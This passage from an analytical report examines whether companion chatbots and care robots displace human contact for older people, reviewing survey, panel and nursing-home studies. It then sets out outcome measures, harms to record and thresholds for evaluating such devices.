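A companion machine can reduce its user's human contact if the user seeks people out less, relatives visit less, or a care provider cuts staff time. Younger adults who use chatbots heavily spend less time with other people, and experiments suggest that AI use causes at least some of the difference. Japanese nursing homes with robots employ more staff than those without, but the data don't show how many hours staff spend with residents. The trials of robots in private homes are too small and short to show whether relatives visit less.

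### With the machine and without it

The effect of a machine on human contact is a difference between two amounts for the same person over the same period:

effect on contact = human contact with the machine − human contact without it

A negative number means substitution. Zero or a positive number means supplementation.

Nobody can observe how much human contact a person has in the same month both with and without a machine, and comparing that month with an earlier one can give the wrong answer. Suppose a woman has ten hours a week of contact with other people in March, gets a talking device in April, and has eight hours a week in October. Her closest friend moved away in June, and without the device she would have had only seven hours. The device added an hour by prompting her to phone her sister, but a comparison with March would suggest that it took away two. Many people lose contact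 in old age as friends fall ill and die, so a before-and-after comparison will tend to make a machine look worse than it is.

The overall effect also hides whose behavior changed:

effect on contact = change by the user + change by family and friends + change by care staff

These changes can run in opposite directions. The woman's device might add an hour of phone calls a week. But her daughter, reassured by an app, might stay half an hour less on Sundays, and the home care agency might replace an hour-long weekly visit with a check on a screen. She would be more sociable but have half an hour less human contact a week overall. A study that measured only her phone calls would find that the device added to her human contact.

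Losing an hour of human contact matters more to some people than to others. If the UK Biobank results for visits are causal, losing one visitor out of ten may do little harm, but losing an only visitor could do a lot.

### Users who see fewer people

Time spent with a chatbot replaces time spent on something else. If it replaces television, the user loses no human contact. But a chat might also satisfy some of the user's wish for company, so they don't call a friend. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack."

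Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. About 12 months later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. The researchers asked how intensively users engaged with the chatbots, whether they used them for company, and how freely they confided in them. In the second survey, the researchers also asked how much time a day users had spent with others in person over the past week, on a six-step scale from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours.

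People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others. After adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the service, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people (a standardized coefficient of −0.17). The coefficients for companionship and confiding were similar, at −0.14 and −0.15. These relationships are weak; the largest accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in time spent with others.

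Heavier users also reported lower well-being, which the researchers measured with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that less in-person time with other people mainly explains this link, but their coefficients suggest that it accounts for only a little over a quarter. The part of the link that runs through in-person time is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02, and the rest is −0.06. The rest was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

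It is also unclear whether chatbot use reduced human contact or a lack of human contact led people to use chatbots more. Although the study lasted a year, Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so the −0.17 comes from comparing people at a single point in time. Suppose a man moves to a new city a few months before that survey, knows nobody there, and spends his evenings talking to a Character.AI character. He would fit the pattern even though the chatbot hadn't reduced his human contact. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to know how much time participants spent with people before their chatbot use increased.

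The study also lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People who had used the chatbots intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this by modeling who came back, but such a model cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for not returning. Another 108 people returned but had stopped using the chatbots. The results were similar with and without them.

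An earlier survey by the same group, of 1,131 Character.AI users, suggests that people with few friends and relatives to confide in might be most at risk. Among them, intensive use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots mainly for company, Stanford HAI reports. Intensive users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful had higher well-being. Users were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether chatbots harmed people with small social networks or whether the unhappiest of them used chatbots most.

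Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, could better separate the two directions because they asked adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia about loneliness and chatbot use four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study had 2,149 participants with an average age of 40, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example to talk regularly or to get advice about their lives.

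In surveys four months apart, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more by the next survey, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated by the next. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said it was intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so might make them lonelier.

Only one of these directions appeared again when Folk and Dunn used a broader set of questions about social connection. People who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be slow to show a real change. Alternatively, the single question about isolation may have picked up passing moods or produced a result by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

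The panel measured "emotional isolation", which is a feeling and so is closer to loneliness than to isolation as cohort studies measure it. The panel therefore does not show whether chatbot users saw fewer people. However, it found that loneliness often comes before chatbot use, which makes it more likely that some of the −0.17 in the Character.AI study comes from people turning to chatbots because they were already alone.

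Randomized experiments avoid this problem, and two of them found that AI replaced some human contact. Osmonbekov reports that the French adults whom Fréget and colleagues assigned to talk with AI ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. In the other experiment, participants who gave up AI assistants reported seeing more people. Both effects could be small, but the experiments are better evidence of cause than either survey.

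Little of this research concerns people in their eighties. The oldest person in the second Character.AI survey was 66, and the average age was 29. A housebound woman of 84 may find it much harder to replace a neglected friendship than a 29-year-old, who will probably meet new people at work.

Substitution also affects people who do not use the machine. When a man stops phoning his brother because he talks to a chatbot instead, the brother also loses that contact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such losses could spread through families and neighborhoods if many people turned to AI for company. A trial that measured only its participants' social contact would miss these losses to other people.

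### Relatives who visit less

Relatives might visit or call less even if the user's own behavior doesn't change. Suppose a son phones his mother every evening to make sure she has taken her pills, and they usually talk for ten minutes about other things. A robot now reminds her and messages him when she has taken them. He no longer needs to call, so on busy evenings he doesn't. He hasn't decided to have less contact with his mother, and he may feel that he is looking after her better than before.

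A machine could also increase visits by placing calls, alerting a daughter that her father has sounded low all week, or giving a grandchild something to play with. Staff and relatives found that care-home robots made visits easier, though not necessarily longer or more frequent.

The Japanese trial of a robot with human operators provides the most direct evidence. It found almost no average change in contact with friends, neighbors and relatives, but it could have missed a loss of a fifth of all contact. The trial also lasted only four weeks, and a daughter who visits every Sunday is unlikely to change her routine that soon. She may do so only once she trusts the device.

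Some family care may be hard for a machine to displace. Anthropologist Jason Danely interviewed people caring for older relatives in Japan and England, and robots never came up. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by AAGE, an association for the anthropology of aging, Danely says the Japanese carers talked about touch and physical closeness. The only technology Danely saw in use was an emergency call button. But these people were already devoting much of their lives to caring, and a relative who visits twice a year out of duty might respond to a robot very differently.

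The Korean nurse Oh Sun-hwa's worry about family visits is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Someone could test it by asking both users and relatives, over at least a year, how often the relatives visit.

### Nursing homes that buy robots

If robots let nursing homes manage with fewer people, homes that buy them should end up with fewer staff. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, tested this with a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Only 2.8% of homes had communication robots meant for comfort and conversation. About 15% had robots that monitored residents, for instance to detect when someone left their bed, and nearly 8% had robots that helped staff lift people.

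Homes with robots employed between 3% and 8% more staff than similar homes without them. The robots may not explain this difference, because homes that buy them tend to be larger and more likely to have a personnel manager. The researchers therefore used differences in public subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures (regional governments) began paying part of the cost of care robots, typically half, up to about $1,000 each. Homes were more likely to have a robot in prefectures that planned to subsidize more of them.

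The reasoning resembles Mendelian randomization, with subsidies in place of genes. If generous prefectures differ in no other way that affects staffing, any extra staff there must be due to the robots. Suppose 10 more homes out of every 100 have robots in generous prefectures, and homes there employ 2.8% more care workers on average. Dividing 2.8% by 0.10 gives an effect of 28% in the homes that bought robots because of the subsidy. The division also multiplies errors by ten, so if generous prefectures would have had 1% more care workers anyway, the estimate would be 10 percentage points too high.

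With this method, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all staff by 26%. The entire increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically significant. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

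These numbers do not show whether residents had more contact with staff, because the survey did not record working hours. Suppose a home replaces four carers who each work 40 hours a week with nine who each work 16. It has five more employees, but total working time falls from 160 hours a week to 144. Eggleston and colleagues say it is still unclear whether staffing per resident rose or fell.

The researchers' revenue results make a large increase in hours less likely. They found no clear effect of robots on revenue growth, and the homes were already nearly full. An average home in the survey had 80 employees, so a 26% increase would add about 21 people. A home probably could not pay for them unless many worked short hours or replaced regular staff. The true effect may also be smaller than 26%. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care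 Quality* nevertheless reports that the method could "confidently isolate" the effect of robots on the workforce, which is a stronger claim than the paper's own conclusion.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found a much smaller difference. Homes that doubled their monitoring robots, from an average of about eight, had about 3% more caregivers, or roughly one more person, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. This result is easier to believe, but it is only a correlation. An expanding home may buy robots and hire staff at the same time.

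The same survey found that homes that added robots restrained residents less often and had fewer bed sores. However, homes with more robots that help with walking and other daily activities had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more. Lee and colleagues also report that care workers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks as robots took over others. If so, residents may have gained contact even where total hours stayed the same. But the homes reported how staff divided their tasks, which does not show how long anyone sat and talked with a resident.

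A monitoring robot can also directly reduce human contact. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used such robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Some of those visits would only have woken a sleeping person, but others might have been the only time anyone spoke to an anxious resident during the night.

Japan's shortage of care workers limits how far these results apply elsewhere. Care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole, so a home with robots has little reason to turn away staff. Regulations require one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the homes averaged more than twice the required staff, so they could have cut staff and apparently did not. A welfare office that buys talking dolls because its budget is shrinking might use them differently. The study also does not cover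 home care, where an agency can shorten a visit or replace it with a remote check.

### Robots that make work for staff

A robot could reduce residents' contact with staff even in a home that keeps all its staff, if the staff spend their time looking after the robot. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a Japanese care home as it introduced a lifting robot called Hug, the robot seal PARO and the humanoid Pepper. The home had 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care staff. Wright concluded that the robots gave staff more tasks, raised costs and "displaced rather than replaced" human labor.

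Staff had the extra work of cleaning, storing and updating the robots and moving them from room to room, which was easy to overlook. Wright explains in the conversation with Danely that this work took the place of skilled care, which involves talking to residents and getting to know them. Carers spoke of the need to be close to the people they looked after, but the robots put more distance between them.

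Most of the care workers rejected a robot that lifts people, even though more than 80% of the workers reported back pain. This was partly because they wanted to care with their own hands. One said the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage." The home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which took over work that staff did not want to do.

Lifting someone out of bed involves touch and usually a few words, so a machine that does it may remove human contact along with the physical strain. Vacuuming involves neither touch nor talk, so a robot that cleans floors could do more for residents' human contact than one that talks to them, if staff spend the time it saves with residents and managers do not use it to cut staff hours.

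Wright observed only one home, but in interviews at several other Japanese care homes that had bought robots, Wright found that staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months. Better designs might need less attention. The extra work that robots create may help explain why Eggleston and colleagues found more staff in homes with robots, since some of the additional part-time workers could be doing that work.

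### The replacement objection

Long before chatbots could hold a good conversation, critics raised the possibility that machines would replace human contact. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot provide real care or companionship, and that using them in aged care would probably reduce the human contact older people get. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed the loss of human contact among the ethical risks of robot care. Staff time is expensive, so an organization under pressure to save money will be tempted to count time with a machine as companionship.

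Many care workers share part of this concern. According to research that Eggleston and colleagues review, nursing staff are more willing to accept robots for physically demanding or indirect tasks than for bathing, feeding, companionship or emotional support.

The usual reply to the concern that machines replace human contact is that the alternative is often no company. A widow who sees nobody from Monday to Saturday does not lose a visitor when she gets a talking device. Osmonbekov reports that Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that chatbots will not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing."

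This reply holds only for people who would have almost no human contact without the machine. Even someone with no friends or family may see a care worker or a welfare officer every week. That visit may be their only human contact, and it is also the contact that a provider could most easily cut after giving them a device. People with nobody else therefore have the most to lose if services are reduced, even though they have little to lose from relatives visiting less.

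The alternative also depends on what a government funds. A city with money for a thousand dolls could pay for telephone callers instead, or introduce lonely clients to one another. Some of these pairs might stay in touch without further help. In Li's experiment, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue after it ended, according to UBC.

Robots can also get people talking to each other, as PARO did in Auckland and robot pets did in Pittsburgh. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review with suggestive evidence that robots increase social interaction. They note that staff often have to help residents use a robot, which creates work but gives residents someone to talk to.

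How people use a robot may therefore matter more than its design. A carer can start a conversation by bringing PARO to a table of six residents and asking what they think of it. But if the carer leaves it on someone's lap and goes to do paperwork, that may end a conversation. If a home buys robots to save labor, carers will be more tempted to leave residents alone with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing AI companions to take part in activities with relatives and friends, so that using one involves other people.

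Some critics object that a machine's company is not real, and that it is wrong to encourage a person with dementia to believe a robot cares about her. This objection is about honesty and dignity, so it would remain even if human contact did not fall, and measuring contact or mortality cannot settle it.

### How much substitution would cancel the benefit

A machine that isolates a few users could still do more good than harm if it relieved enough loneliness. If the pooled ratios from the cohort studies are causal and multiply, loneliness raises the death rate to 1.14 times its normal level, isolation raises it to 1.32 times, and the two together raise it to 1.14 × 1.32 = 1.50 times.

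Take a group of people who are lonely but not isolated, so that their death rate is 1.14 times normal. A device ends loneliness in 20% of them. The average rate falls to

0.80 × 1.14 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 1.112

which is a reduction of about 2.5%. Now suppose the device also makes a share *s* of its users isolated, and that this is equally likely whether or not it relieved their loneliness. The average rate becomes

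1.112 × (1 + 0.32 × *s*)

This equals the original 1.14 when *s* is 0.079. The device therefore has no net benefit if it isolates about 8% of users, and above that level it shortens lives on average. If 15% of people who are neither lonely nor isolated die within ten years, relieving the loneliness prevents about four deaths per 1,000 users, roughly as many as isolating 8% of them causes.

Isolating two people cancels the benefit of ending loneliness for five. A loneliness questionnaire would detect the improvement in the five but could easily miss the harm to the two, because people who have come to prefer the device may not feel lonely.

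The break-even point depends heavily on the ratios. If isolation were no more dangerous than loneliness, with a ratio of 1.14 for each, the device could isolate 18% of its users before losing its benefit. With a loneliness ratio of 1.06, which Foster and colleagues found after extensive adjustment, the limit would be under 4%.

The case for a device is stronger for people who are both lonely and isolated, because they already count as isolated. A device could still reduce the little contact they have, which a yes-or-no measure of isolation would not show. They also have more to gain from human contact. Ending isolation for about 10% of them would lower the group's average death rate as much as ending loneliness for 20%.

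A small trial could not show whether a device had reached the 8% threshold. In the Japanese trial, 34 people with a robot finished, and 8% of 34 is fewer than three people.

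## What an evaluation should measure

Most evaluations of companion machines have focused on loneliness or mood. A better loneliness score is worthwhile in itself, but it would be evidence of longer life only under conditions that no study has shown to hold for these machines. An evaluation must also measure health, harm and human contact, and conversations with a machine must not inflate the measure of contact.

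### When a loneliness score can stand in for survival

Researchers in many fields use surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that such trials can mislead about benefits, and can miss harms because they tend to be small and short.

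In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. Applied to a companion device and a loneliness score, his main conditions are:

1. The device changes the score.
2. The score predicts death.
3. The device's whole effect on death runs through the score.

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for testing surrogates, gives the last condition as an equation. In words, it is:

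death rate, given the score and the device = death rate, given the score alone

People with the same loneliness score would then die at the same rate whether or not they had a device. In the invented trial below, 50% of the people without a device are lonely at the end, compared with 30% of those with one.

| | No device | Device that acts only through loneliness | Device that also delays help |
|---|---|---|---|
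| Lonely at the end | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Deaths among lonely people | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Deaths among everyone else | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Deaths overall | 10% | 9.2% | 10.2% |

Suppose two devices relieve loneliness equally well, and lonely people die more often in every group. One device also leads neighbors to check on its users less, which adds a percentage point to the risk of death at every level of loneliness. That device raises deaths overall, but it would score as well as the other in a trial that measured only loneliness.

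A loneliness score can also improve while survival stays the same. This would happen if illness had caused both the loneliness and the risk of death, or if a woman answered the questions differently because she now counted her doll as company, even though nothing that affects her health had changed.

Testing a surrogate properly requires a trial in which the treatment changed the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, describes the usual tests. The treatment must improve both the surrogate and the real outcome, the two must be correlated, and the effect on the real outcome must lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate. No trial has shown that a companion machine affects survival, so researchers cannot yet run these tests on a loneliness score as a surrogate for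 survival.

The last test is also weak, since an effect can lose significance just because the trial is small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists lack of statistical power as one reason a single trial can rarely confirm the condition. The people who are still lonely after getting a device are also not a random group. They may be the sickest users, so comparing them with lonely people who have no device could mislead in either direction.

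*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. A more practical approach is to pool many trials and see whether the interventions that relieved more loneliness also prevented more deaths. Smith and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 21 trials of human support and did not find one.

An evaluation should record deaths even if there will probably be too few to analyze. Manyara and colleagues recommend collecting the real outcome alongside the surrogate that stands in for it, partly so that later researchers can test the surrogate. They also recommend telling participants when a trial relies on a surrogate, but they found no published trial report that described doing so. Someone who agrees to live with a robot for a year should know whether the study can show that the robot will help them live longer.

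### Loneliness questionnaires

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, such as "I lack companionship." People rate each from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 20 and 80. A three-question version, scored from 3 to 9, covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025), a report for the British government, examined 50 studies that tracked loneliness during a program. Of these, 21 used the full scale or one of its longer versions, and 11 used the three-question version.

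A machine could improve some answers on the UCLA Loneliness Scale without bringing the user closer to other people. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) lists all 20 items. A widow with a talking doll might truthfully report that she no longer lacks companionship and can find it when she wants it. She would have less reason to change her answer to "I feel part of a group of friends." An evaluation should publish the results for each item and ask users afterward whether they were thinking of the device. Rewriting the items to exclude machines would be clearer, but the scores would no longer be comparable with those from older studies.

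Researchers do not agree on how large a change matters. Tang and colleagues used 2.86 points on the full scale. *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, the plan for a French study of robots that carry video calls, treats a fall of 15% as clinically relevant. That is a drop of 4.7 points from the assumed average score.

Neither threshold shows whether a particular person has improved, because scores also vary from week to week. Maes and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between two sets of scores from the same people up to a month apart. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, one person's score has to move by about

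1.96 × 10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.83)) = 11.4 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, a study of online therapy, set a lower bar, equivalent to about 6 points on the full scale. But it estimated the error from how consistently people answer at one sitting, which leaves out variation between weeks. Averages are steadier than individual scores, so a trial can detect a difference of 3 points between groups without being able to tell which users benefited.

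It is also unclear how well the scale detects real change. *Systematic review of psychometric properties and cross-cultural adaptation* (Alsubheen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) examined 81 studies of the scale and found that information on this was "consistently lacking." Alma Economics describes a large English program that improved people's well-being but not their loneliness scores. Either the program did not relieve loneliness or the questions did not detect the relief.

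Sorting people into "lonely" and "not lonely" makes the results less reliable. In *Measuring loneliness*, Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024) gave 1,742 French midwifery students both the 20-question and the three-question versions of a loneliness scale. The two versions related to depression and anxiety in much the same way, but with a cut-off applied, they often classed the same student differently. In *Single-item versus scale*, a study of more than 43,000 Canadians, a single question classed 24% as lonely and the three-question scale 23%, but the two methods classed 19% of people differently. A supplier that reports how many users "are no longer lonely" may be counting people whose scores moved by one point across the cut-off, so an evaluation should report average scores as well.

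Some researchers alter the scale or its scoring. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants* used eight items with five possible answers each, then divided each person's total by 20, the number of items in the full scale. Those scores are not directly comparable with results from another device.

The De Jong Gierveld scale, developed for older adults, has 11 statements and is scored from 0 to 11. A shorter version has six statements and is scored from 0 to 6. Both give separate scores for emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond, and social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. The separate scores are useful for judging a machine. A doll might ease "a general sense of emptiness," which is part of the emotional score. But if more users also report having plenty of people to lean on, which is part of the social score, a contact diary should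 show where those people came from.

The scoring is coarse because "more or less" counts as lonely on every statement. A man who used to answer "yes" to "I miss having people around" and now answers "more or less" gets the same score as before. Maes and colleagues found no study that measured how closely people's scores agreed when they answered twice within a month, so the scale's short-term reliability is uncertain. There is also no settled threshold for a meaningful change. *Evaluation design for a complex intervention program targeting loneliness* describes a Dutch program whose evaluation was designed to detect a 10% difference in average scores, which is only about a quarter of a point, judging by the paper's other figures.

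The choice of loneliness scale can decide whether a program appears to work. In the Texas telephone trial, Kahlon and colleagues found a difference of 0.48 standard deviations on the three-question UCLA scale but only 0.17, with no clear effect, on the De Jong Gierveld scale. Researchers should name their main scale in advance and report the results from both, whatever they are.

How people answer also depends on who asks. Participants may want to please the provider, and Alma Economics heard of one large program that stopped measuring loneliness because its volunteers were uncomfortable with the questions. The questions should be asked by an interviewer with no connection to the supplier, not by the device, and at a time unrelated to when the person last used it.

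### Counting human contact

The short Lubben Social Network Scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, for a total of up to 30. A person who scores below 12 usually counts as isolated. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that such a score means having, on average, fewer than two people available for each kind of contact or support.

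The scale counts the people in someone's life but doesn't measure how much time that person spends with them. If a daughter goes from visiting every day to visiting once a month, her mother's answer to the contact question stays the same. The answers are also grouped into bands. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* lists a score of 3 for three or four people and 4 for five to eight, so a woman whose regular contacts drop from eight to five loses no points. There is no standard threshold for a meaningful change in score, and a one-point rise can mean going from nobody to one person or from four people to five.

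A contact diary is better at showing whether a companion or robot is replacing human contact. For seven days, the user records every conversation with another person, how long it lasted, whether it was in person or remote, and who started it. Researchers then add up the minutes and the number of contacts of each kind. They should also report how many users had no visitors, because an average can hide the loss of someone's only visitor.

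Diaries of social contact are tedious to keep, and people forget entries or happen to record an unusual week. Keeping one may also prompt somebody to phone a friend. Relatives who are regularly in touch could keep a short record of their own visits and calls as a check, which might reveal a change the user had not noticed. Both records have to start before the device arrives and continue afterwards, in the comparison group as well.

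Phone records give the number, length and direction of calls without relying on memory, but they miss visits, and a sales call looks much like a call from family. A log from the device alone is worse, because if a daughter moves her Sunday call from the telephone to the device, the log shows a new call although her mother has gained no contact. Researchers therefore need both phone records and device logs.

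Wearable tags can detect when two wearers are close together, and door or room sensors can suggest that a visitor has come. These measurements need no effort from the user, but people can be in the same room without talking. Tags miss visitors who aren't wearing one, and a door sensor can't distinguish a friend's visit from a parcel delivery. Microphones that count minutes of speech might include speech from the television or, in these studies, the robot. Checking a few weeks of sensor data against diaries would be more useful than collecting a year of data that nobody can interpret.

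### Staff minutes per resident

Payroll records can be used to calculate a care home's paid staff hours per resident, but they don't show how much of that time staff spend with residents. To measure this, observers can check each resident at fixed intervals and record who is there and what they are doing. If a carer is with a resident at 12 of 96 checks made every five minutes over eight hours, the resident received about 60 minutes of staff time.

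Observers should distinguish conversation, physical care and help with the robot. Time a carer spends sitting with a resident while they both stroke PARO counts as human contact, but time spent cleaning PARO in a storeroom does not. Staff may be more attentive when watched, and daytime observation misses the night, when monitoring robots may replace visits. For home care, the arrival and departure times of each visit are a better source than observation, with remote checks counted separately. Losing five minutes of contact could be trivial on a busy ward but serious for someone whose carer stays for only fifteen minutes.

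### People with dementia

Many people with dementia can still describe their social lives if the questions are simple. Sommerlad (2025), in *Development and validation of new measure to assess social connection*, reports that an earlier search found 38 measures used in care homes, none with enough evidence to recommend it. His team therefore developed SONNET, a questionnaire on loneliness and social engagement with one version for residents and another for staff. Of the 111 residents who tried it, 40 had dementia. Residents' answers were complete 86.8% of the time, and staff answers were complete 98.8% of the time.

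*Development and testing of a new measure of social connection* (Bethell, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the final 12-question version of SONNET and a further test with 52 pairs of residents and staff. About two-thirds of the residents had dementia, and the measure's reliability was promising. SONNET is probably the best starting point for a trial in care homes, but Sommerlad notes that nobody has yet tested whether it detects change over time.

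Proxy ratings, in which a carer or relative answers on a resident's behalf, are the usual alternative to asking the resident. A carer can see that a woman sits alone, but has to guess whether she minds. Knowing whether she has a robot may also affect the carer's rating, as may being tired, hopeful or new to the job. Where residents can answer for themselves, even in part, researchers should collect both their answers and the proxy ratings and report them separately.

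Agitation scales record behavior, so a score can improve without the resident feeling better. On the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, staff rate how often each of 29 behaviors, such as pacing or shouting, occurred over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). A resident who has given up calling for company would score lower than one who still calls. A higher dose of a sedating drug would also lower the score, which is a reason to record prescriptions. A fall in the total matters most if the behavior that decreased had distressed the resident, and a smaller burden on staff is a separate benefit.

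Engagement scales often count attention to the robot along with attention to people, so researchers should score the two separately. Trials are also hard to compare because many researchers invent their own scales. In *Home‐ and community‐level predictors of social connection in nursing home residents*, a review of 45 studies, the most common approach was a measure of social engagement made for a single study.

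One partial remedy is to film residents when the robot is out of the room. Raters who do not know which residents use it can then judge their mood and contact with others. This also tests whether any benefit outlasts the session.

### Health outcomes that come sooner than death

An evaluation should measure health problems that are common enough to study within a year or two and that matter to people whether or not they predict death. A device can distort the records of several of these problems, so the device group and the comparison group need the same measurements from a source outside the device.

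| Outcome | How to record it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | A monthly calendar and a follow-up call | A device that detects falls adds falls to the record that would otherwise go unnoticed |
| Hospital admissions | Hospital records, with emergencies listed separately | Good advice may send more people to hospital and save some of them |
| Missed medicines | Pill counts or pharmacy records | A user may tell the device that she has taken a pill when she hasn't |
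| Depression | A 15-question depression scale | Users may give answers that please the supplier |
| Functional decline | The Barthel Index, which covers ten everyday tasks such as dressing | Some users may manage a task only when the device prompts them |
| Entry to a care home | Administrative records | Relatives may accept more danger at home because the device reassures them |

The time a person spends on the floor after a fall may be more informative than the number of falls, since an alert cannot prevent a fall but can shorten the wait for help. Hospital admissions also need careful interpretation, because a device that gets a woman with chest pain to hospital has worked as intended, even though it makes the admission figures look worse.

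Public insurers often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life:

quality-adjusted life years = years lived × quality of life, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health)

If a device raises someone's quality of life from 0.60 to 0.63 for two years, it adds 0.06 of a quality-adjusted life year. The quality figure often comes from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It has no question about loneliness, so a companion that made someone much less lonely could appear to achieve nothing unless it also relieved anxiety or depression. An evaluation that relies on the EQ-5D should also report loneliness.

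### Harms to record

Researchers should assess dependence by asking whether users have tried to cut down, turned down invitations or become upset when the device was unavailable. Relatives may notice signs that the user does not. Heavy use is not enough to show dependence, since someone who lives alone may talk to a device for hours and still go out when a friend calls.

Lending people a companion for a trial and then taking it back may cause distress. The team should interview users about a month after taking the device back and, if possible, return it to anyone badly affected. Companies also close, end subscriptions and change a companion's personality in an update. Evaluators should record each of these events and ask users how it affected them.

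People with dementia may believe that a robot is alive or that it loves them. Researchers can record whether a resident holds such a belief, whether staff encouraged it and whether it led to distress, for instance because the resident thought a robot seal was hungry. Families and ethics committees would still have to judge whether the deception is acceptable, but they can use these records to see how often the question arises.

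Unsafe advice is too rare to show up in a satisfaction survey. Clinicians could review a random sample of conversations, with the users' consent, and also test the device with prepared situations, such as a user who describes stroke symptoms or asks about doubling a dose. They should repeat the tests after every major update, because a new language model may answer differently.

To find the emergencies a device missed, researchers need a full list from another source, such as ambulance records and interviews. The device's own log may show 40 alerts, all correct, but omit ten falls that the device failed to detect. The evaluation should also record how long help took to arrive. It should count false alarms too, because carers may start to ignore a device that often raises them.

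An evaluation should also cover loss of privacy, which is easiest to overlook when nothing goes wrong. Researchers should document what the device records, who can read it, and whether users understand this. They should ask visitors too, since a microphone in a living room also records them. The results should include people who refuse or return a device over privacy, rather than dropping them from the analysis.

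### A minimum set

A small program could not afford every measure above. The set below covers the main steps by which a machine could lengthen life. For very frail people, the three-question UCLA Loneliness Scale could replace the full version, though it is less precise.

| Outcome | Instrument | Timing | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20-question UCLA scale, with the six-statement De Jong Gierveld scale | Before delivery, at 3, 6 and 12 months, and a month after any withdrawal | The machine relieves loneliness |
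| Loneliness and engagement in dementia | SONNET, with separate scores from residents and staff | Before delivery, then at 3, 6 and 12 months | The machine relieves loneliness |
| Social network | Six-question Lubben scale | Before delivery and at 12 months | The machine reduces isolation |
| Contact with family and friends | Seven-day diary, relatives' reports and phone records | Before delivery, then at 3, 6 and 12 months | The machine does not reduce human contact |
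| Contact with paid carers | Home visit times, or regular checks in care homes | Before delivery, then at 6 and 12 months | The machine does not reduce human contact |
| Falls, emergency admissions and missed medicines | Calendars, hospital records and pill counts | Throughout | The machine improves health, through company or in some other way |
| Death | National death register | Throughout, and for years afterward | Survival improves when loneliness or isolation falls |
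| Harms | Interviews, reviewed conversations and an independent list of emergencies | Throughout, and a month after any withdrawal | The machine does no damage that a loneliness score would miss |

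## How a trial should be designed and how large it must be

A trial with one or two thousand participants could show whether a companion device relieves loneliness without reducing human contact, but not whether it lengthens life. The likely effect on mortality is so small that researchers would have to record tens of thousands of deaths to detect it. Public programs that hand out devices by lottery and follow their users through death registers could detect an effect that is larger than expected.

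### What to compare the device with

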